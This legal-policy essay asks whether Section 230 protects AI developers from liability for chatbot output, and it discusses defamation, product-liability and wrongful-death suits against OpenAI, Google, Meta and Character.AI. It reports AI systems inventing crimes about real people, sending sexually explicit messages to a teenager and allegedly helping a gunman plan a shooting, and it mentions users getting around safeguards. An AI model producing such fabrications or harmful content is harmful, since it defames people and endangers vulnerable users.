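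The argument that the prompt makes the user responsible for the output works when the user asks for the unlawful statement, as in the lawn-mower example. But a user who asks about a rival's criminal record has not made up the conviction that the chatbot reports. To hold the user solely responsible for that answer, a court would have to treat anyone who causes an output as its author and ignore the words "in part" in Section 230's definition of an information content provider.

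By 2026 Miers had changed her mind about whether Section 230 protects AI companies. She told Reason that chatbots are "tightly controlled, expressive systems reflecting the intentions of their developers," and that developers are at least partial creators of what the chatbots generate, which puts the developers outside the law's protection. She still thought it hard to justify liability where a company had reasonable safeguards and a user deliberately got around them. She expected generative AI to eventually need its own immunity.

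Her newer position fits the statute better, although "tightly controlled" seems too strong. Google sets limits on its chatbot Gemini but cannot predict every answer, and it presumably does not intend the false ones. Duffield made a related point in the interview, saying that an odd hand in a painting may tell the viewer something about what the artist was attempting, whereas an extra finger in a generated image means nothing because nobody intended it. The lack of intent makes it awkward to call a model's errors the developer's "editorial framing," but it doesn't make them another person's information, because the definition requires responsibility for creating or developing content and does not mention intention.

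Reason also considered whether the chatbot itself could be the other content provider, which would protect the company because the speaker was its own software. But the statute defines a content provider as a "person or entity," an unnatural description of a program. Volokh objected that if the company were shielded from liability for a program's libels, the victim would have nobody to sue.

### From user-made to company-made

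EFF's *Generative AI and Section 230* places outputs on a spectrum. At one end is harmful content that the user generated, for which the company keeps its protection. At the other is content to which the company materially contributed in a harmful way. In EFF's view, a company is protected when its model merely aggregates existing information, even if it is defamatory, because somebody else had already published it, but not when the model fabricates something harmful. Outputs that blend the user's contribution with the model's fall in between, and EFF would leave these to the courts because it doubts that Congress could write a good general rule in advance.

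This is probably the most workable position, and it matches what Duffield's principles imply. But it has a drawback that his 2021 paper gives reason to worry about. A judge must compare an answer with its sources to tell aggregation from fabrication. That may be easy if the answer includes links, but an answer generated from training data alone may have no identifiable source. The company may then have to hand over evidence about the prompt and the model before anyone can say where a statement came from, and by that point it has lost much of the benefit of an early dismissal.

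A German case shows how a court might apply the comparison when an answer includes links. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, had falsely connected two Munich publishers with scams and subscription traps. Glyn Moody reports on Techdirt that the Regional Court of Munich temporarily barred Google from repeating the claims. The court found that the system had confused the publishers with dubious companies and drawn connections that appeared in none of the linked sources. It therefore treated the overview as Google's own content. German courts do not apply Section 230, but the reasoning is close to Volokh's, and the case concerned a search engine, the product Miers had used as her model in 2023.

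### The first American rulings

As of December 2026, no American court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's answer. *Defamation by chatbot*, an undated Daily Journal article, also found no ruling explicitly extending the immunity to generative AI output. Part of the reason is that defendants have not always raised the defence. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, OpenAI could have raised it in Walters v. OpenAI but chose to rely on ordinary defamation law, and won without risking an adverse precedent.

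The closest decisions concern advertising. In Bouck v. Meta, investors said they had lost money in a scheme to inflate the price of a Chinese penny stock. They had clicked on Facebook and Instagram advertisements. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Set to Face Fraudulent Pennystock Scam Advertisement Claims* (2026) reported that these featured business celebrities such as Kevin O'Leary. The investors alleged that the scammers had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that generates further text, images and video to promote an advertiser's message.

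On 24 March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg, a federal trial judge in California, refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He accepted that the tool would not have produced the wording without the scammers' "inspiration," but called the language "still the creation of Meta." The same day he dismissed Suddeth v. Meta, a companion case about similar scams. The plaintiffs said that Meta's algorithms had amplified the fraudulent advertisements, but Seeborg held that the algorithms were neutral tools for spreading content that the scammers alone had developed.

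Duffield's 2021 paper supports the result in Suddeth. In Bouck, two of his principles conflict. The scammers misused a tool that honest advertisers also use, so they are responsible under the rule he gave in the interview. But Meta's software allegedly wrote some of the false statements, and he had said that a provider that helps create content loses its protection. The statute's phrase "in part" favours the second principle. Even if the scammers are fully to blame for the fraud, Meta would still have helped create any false statements its software wrote.

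According to *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, the ruling could be read to mean that Section 230 covers a model's output only where it repeats existing material verbatim. Volokh and EFF would both protect some paraphrases too. Seeborg did not need to go that far, because he was deciding only whether the investors' allegations, if true, would defeat the defence. He left open whether Meta's contribution was in fact material. He also relied on an earlier case, Forrest v. Meta, in which a court accepted that optimising an advertisement's appearance to attract clicks could be enough to lose protection. Duffield feared this kind of reasoning when he warned that resizing a photograph might one day count as creation. Generating new sentences is a much stronger basis for denying protection than either of those visual changes.

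The investors' success lasted less than three months. Meta argued that if it had helped write the advertisements, the suit was about its own false statements in connection with the sale of securities, and a 1998 federal law bars investors from bringing such a suit under state law. Seeborg agreed and dismissed the case on 11 June. In July another judge dismissed two related suits against Meta on the same ground.

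Outside advertising, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit over false statements by Google's AI may be a more direct test. In July 2026, a judge ordered Google to defend the suit, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

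## What each answer means for AI developers, 2023 to 2026

Google did not invoke Section 230 when it moved to dismiss Starbuck's suit, so even that case has not yet tested whether the statute covers a chatbot's answer.

If model output is third-party content, a developer can defeat most civil claims based on the content of that output. The person who misused the model is responsible for the harm, as Duffield wants. Federal prosecutors could still charge the developer, and customers could sue it over false promises it made about its product.

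If the output is the developer's own speech, Section 230 does not protect the developer, but the plaintiff still has to prove an ordinary legal claim. In a libel case, the plaintiff must show that a false and damaging statement about them reached someone else and that the company was at fault. A public figure must prove "actual malice," meaning that the company knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The developer can also raise First Amendment defences. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, saw many obstacles to holding anyone liable for what a model generates. One is proving the developer's state of mind, since the developer usually has not seen a sentence before the user reads it. They opposed both blanket immunity and broad liability, and wanted the law to encourage investment in safer designs.

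### Four examples

| What happens | If the output is third-party content | If the output is the developer's own speech |
|---|---|---|
| A user requests a libel and posts it | The victim can sue only the user | The victim can sue both, but will struggle to show that the developer was at fault |
| A user asks an innocent question and the model invents a crime | The victim may have nobody to sue | The victim can sue the developer and must prove fault |
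| Someone retrains an open model to make illegal images | Prosecutors charge that person, and Section 230 bars most civil claims against the original developer | Prosecutors charge that person, and a civil plaintiff must connect the original developer to images from an altered model |
| A family blames a companion chatbot's messages for a teenager's death | Section 230 bars claims based on the messages, though some design-defect claims may survive | The family must prove that the company owed a duty and caused the death, and must overcome the First Amendment |

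Duffield's rule that the user is responsible for misuse works well in the first and third examples, where the classification of the output makes little difference. When a man asks a chatbot to write that his neighbour is a thief, he made up the accusation and is the only one who reads the output. The damage begins when he posts it, and the neighbour can sue him. The person who retrains an open model has also chosen to break the law, using a copy that the original developer can't supervise. The developer would be in a worse position if it had trained the model on illegal images itself.

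In the second example, the user did not misuse the model. Volokh's objection that immunity could leave a libelled person with nobody to sue applies here. In ordinary online libel, as the Daily Journal article points out, the victim can at least in theory sue the person who wrote the post. When a model invents an accusation, no person wrote it. The user might be liable for repeating it, but not if he keeps the answer to himself, and perhaps not if he reasonably believed it.

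If Section 230 covered false accusations that an AI model generates, the law would hold nobody responsible for them, even when the victim knew exactly where they came from. That is hard to reconcile with Duffield's argument, which depends on there being a wrongdoer to hold responsible instead of the toolmaker. A defender of immunity can reply that Section 230 already leaves some victims without a practical remedy, such as Kenneth Zeran, who never learned who had posted the advertisements with his telephone number. But whoever wrote those advertisements was still legally responsible for them.

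The fourth example is harder still, because the user may also be the victim. A teenager who confides in a companion chatbot is using it as its maker intended. The teenager's family might try to avoid Section 230 by blaming the product's design, as the plaintiffs suing Meta did. But a court can consider autoplay without considering any particular video, whereas a companion chatbot's design consists largely of how it talks. If the family's evidence is a series of messages, their claim looks more like a claim about content than the Instagram claims do.

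### Libel suits against OpenAI and Google

Walters v. OpenAI began with a question much like the one in the second example. In May 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl gave ChatGPT a link to a gun-rights group's lawsuit against Washington state's attorney general and asked for a summary. ChatGPT first replied that it could not open documents, but later produced a summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was the defendant, accused of embezzling from the group. Riehl was on the group's board and had the real complaint, and he knew within 90 minutes that the summary was false.

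OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) did not rely on Section 230. The company argued that nobody could reasonably have taken the output as fact, that Walters could not prove actual malice, and that he had suffered no harm. It added that the outcome would be the same for "a newspaper, book, or blog," which fits the view that output is the developer's own speech.

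The Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. Walters had argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would make mistakes. In a passage Goldman quotes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the court reasoned that accepting this argument would make developers liable for every error, however careful they had been, and so unable to operate a large language model at all. The court also gave weight to OpenAI's warnings to users and its efforts to reduce errors.

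The decision shows that a developer can win without Section 230, though the facts unusually favoured OpenAI. Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual damages and had never asked for a correction. The case still went through discovery before OpenAI won, and Goldman counted at least six defence lawyers from three firms, an expense OpenAI can afford. Goldman also notes that courts may judge a company's care by industry practice, which OpenAI largely sets and smaller developers may be unable to match.

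Starbuck's complaint differs because he says he warned Google first. He complained publicly about Bard, the predecessor of Google's Gemini chatbot, in December 2023, and Google's legal department received letters from him dated 31 July and 12 August 2025. His suit concerns 22 statements that he dates to the weeks after those letters. They include accusations of rape and a claim that he shot a man in the leg. Google replied that he had deliberately misused its tools to make them "hallucinate" and had not named anyone they misled (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*).

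In 2026, Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Google had challenged only the evidence of publication, actual malice and damages, and had assumed for its motion that AI output can be defamatory. Delaware's rules let a complaint proceed if success is merely possible. Adams provisionally accepted the chatbot's alleged statement that it had given false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users. Google called the statement unreliable because Starbuck was otherwise arguing that the chatbot's statements about him were false. The ruling sends the case to discovery, but it is weak evidence that Starbuck will win.

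James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, also says he gave Google notice. Google's AI Overviews allegedly said that he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Illinois let part of his suit proceed in September 2026. His amended complaint of 14 October alleges that Google apologised privately but that new false statements appeared as late as 28 September. Google reportedly argues that its disclaimers would stop ordinary users from treating the overviews as fact, an argument Mealey's *Google* (2026) also describes. Google does not appear to have relied on Section 230.

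These cases suggest that, if output is the developer's own speech, the danger of a libel suit will often depend on whether someone had already complained to the developer about the error. Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew of the false summary. Someone who has repeatedly told Google about an error can more plausibly argue that Google was reckless if the error appears again. The result would resemble the rule in the CompuServe case, under which a distributor could be held liable once it had reason to know of a libel.

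But complying would be harder than deleting a post, because a model can produce the same accusation again in different words. A cautious company might instead make its chatbot refuse all questions about anyone who complains. That would also suppress accurate answers and give people with something to hide a reason to complain. Duffield's concern about bad actors gaming user flagging applies here too.

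The Munich court went further against Google than any American court has. The publishers had sent Google a cease-and-desist letter, but the company had not corrected the overviews, according to ASIS International. Google argued that the content was not its own, as an American defendant might under Section 230, but the court rejected that argument under German law.

### Deaths, a shooting and Florida's lawsuit

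Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, Sewell, died by suicide. He had spent months talking to chatbots on the company's service, Character.AI. In her Senate testimony, Garcia (2025) described sexually explicit messages that the chatbots had sent him and said that an adult who sent a child the same messages would be in prison. The company argued that the messages were speech protected by the First Amendment. It does not appear to have relied on Section 230 in its motion to dismiss.

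In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case continue. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court thought the defendants plausibly owed a duty of care because the risks of human-like chatbots were foreseeable. The court put off deciding defences that depended on treating the defendants as publishers. The claims of defective design and failure to warn survived, but the court did not finally decide whether a chatbot is a "product." The parties then settled, according to Mondaq's *How generative AI cos can navigate product liability claims*, so the court never ruled on whether the company was liable.

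OpenAI took a different approach in Raine v. OpenAI, a San Francisco suit by the family of a teenager who died by suicide after using ChatGPT. It argued that Section 230 bars the family's claims, according to an NBC News report that 1001rss reposted as *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. It also blamed misuse of ChatGPT. No court appears to have ruled on the Section 230 defence.

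OpenAI's reference to misuse shows a problem with Duffield's rule. His examples of misuse involve people who set out to do something illegal, such as copying tapes or making abusive images. But a company can write terms of use that forbid much more, and then describe any harmful conversation as a breach. If a breach makes a distressed teenager a misuser, the rule holds him responsible for his own injury. Nothing Duffield said in the interview requires that result, but he did not say how to tell misuse from ordinary use that goes badly.

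A shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 fits his rule better. The widow of a man killed in the attack says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). She replied in October 2026 that OpenAI could not use the First Amendment to shield its conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). The gunman is plainly responsible, but whether OpenAI shares that responsibility may depend on what ChatGPT told him and what the company could have noticed.

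Florida has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in what Rinkerman (2026) calls the first such suit by a state. The Florida Attorney General's complaint relies on a state law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. It alleges that OpenAI misrepresented ChatGPT and released it carelessly, and that the product has helped mass shooters, encouraged suicides and addicted children. If output is third-party content, Section 230 could defeat the parts of the case that depend on ChatGPT's responses to users. It would be much less useful against the claim that OpenAI misled the public about ChatGPT.

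A federal judge sent Florida's case against OpenAI back to state court in September 2026 (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The ruling concerned which court should hear the case, and it is not yet clear whether OpenAI will invoke Section 230. On 28 September, the state asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new ChatGPT models (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*).

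### What Duffield expected control to cost

An order of that kind would control the toolmaker rather than the person who misuses the tool, which Duffield warned against in his Human Progress interview. He predicted that regulation strict enough to prevent every misuse would probably restrict who could use AI rather than what models may produce. He worried that the law might leave no alternative to closed models, and that ordinary people would then fall further behind those who already had money and power. He didn't object to a company choosing to keep its model closed.

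Duffield also expected closed AI to become military AI. He argued that if only governments and universities could develop a risky technology, governments would fund most of the work and direct it toward their own purposes, as with nuclear energy. He called this the worst case and thought it unlikely at the time because legislators had more pressing concerns.

Duffield said this about regulation, so applying it to lawsuits is an inference. The inference is most convincing for open models. OpenAI can add a warning to ChatGPT or block a dangerous answer after a complaint, but a developer cannot recall files that thousands of people have downloaded. If courts made developers pay for whatever others did with those files, keeping a model closed would be safer. A large company could also pay the legal costs more easily than a volunteer project.

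So far the evidence is limited. The defendants in the main chatbot suits ran closed services, and none of these cases has forced an open model off the market. In late 2025, while Garcia's suit was pending, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. This restricted access, but many people who share Duffield's general view would accept such a limit for children. The prediction about military development applies least well, because awarding damages does not reserve research for the government.

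Duffield acknowledged that wide access was dangerous. He said society is lucky that most would-be terrorists "just aren't very bright." The FBI sometimes supplies a fake bomb to an incompetent plotter and then arrests him. An AI assistant might help the same man build a real one, and "it's not going to arrest them afterwards." Duffield still favoured wide access because he expected many misuses to be worse without it and wanted society to discover the dangers early enough for the lessons to inform later systems.

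His first reason works better for some dangers than others. If everyone can make convincing fake videos, people may learn to distrust them, whereas if only a government had the technology, it could deceive people more easily. But access to the same assistant doesn't make a bomber's neighbours any safer. His second reason assumes that early mistakes will be small enough to learn from.

### Proposals in Washington

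Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act in June 2023. It would have removed Section 230's protection against civil claims and criminal charges where the underlying conduct involved the use or provision of generative AI. Hawley tried to pass it by unanimous consent that December, but Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, objected. The bill's wording was so broad that it could have exposed a platform to claims over a post that a user wrote and only corrected with the platform's AI tool, even though the user supplied everything unlawful in it.

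In his March 2026 testimony, Brad Carson asked Congress for a narrower clarification, which would not have this effect because it would leave a platform's protection for hosting intact. Plaintiffs could sue the model's developer but would still have to prove their claims, as described in the table's last column.

Later bills deal with liability more directly. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for defective design or inadequate warnings. Businesses that deploy a system would also be liable if they substantially modify it or deliberately misuse it. The rule for modified systems matches Duffield's view of the person who retrains an open model, but the rule for developers conflicts with his view that toolmakers should not be held responsible. The GUARD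 Act, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the following month, would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify users' ages. Duffield's objections to identity checks on social media would also apply to checks on adults who want to talk to a chatbot anonymously.

The White House moved closer to Duffield's position in March 2026, when it recommended that Congress stop states from penalising AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. Such a law would protect the original developer when someone retrains a model to make illegal images, and it might defeat Florida's allegations about mass shooters. It would not obviously help Google against Starbuck or OpenAI against the Raine family, because those plaintiffs blame the model's answers, not a user's crime.
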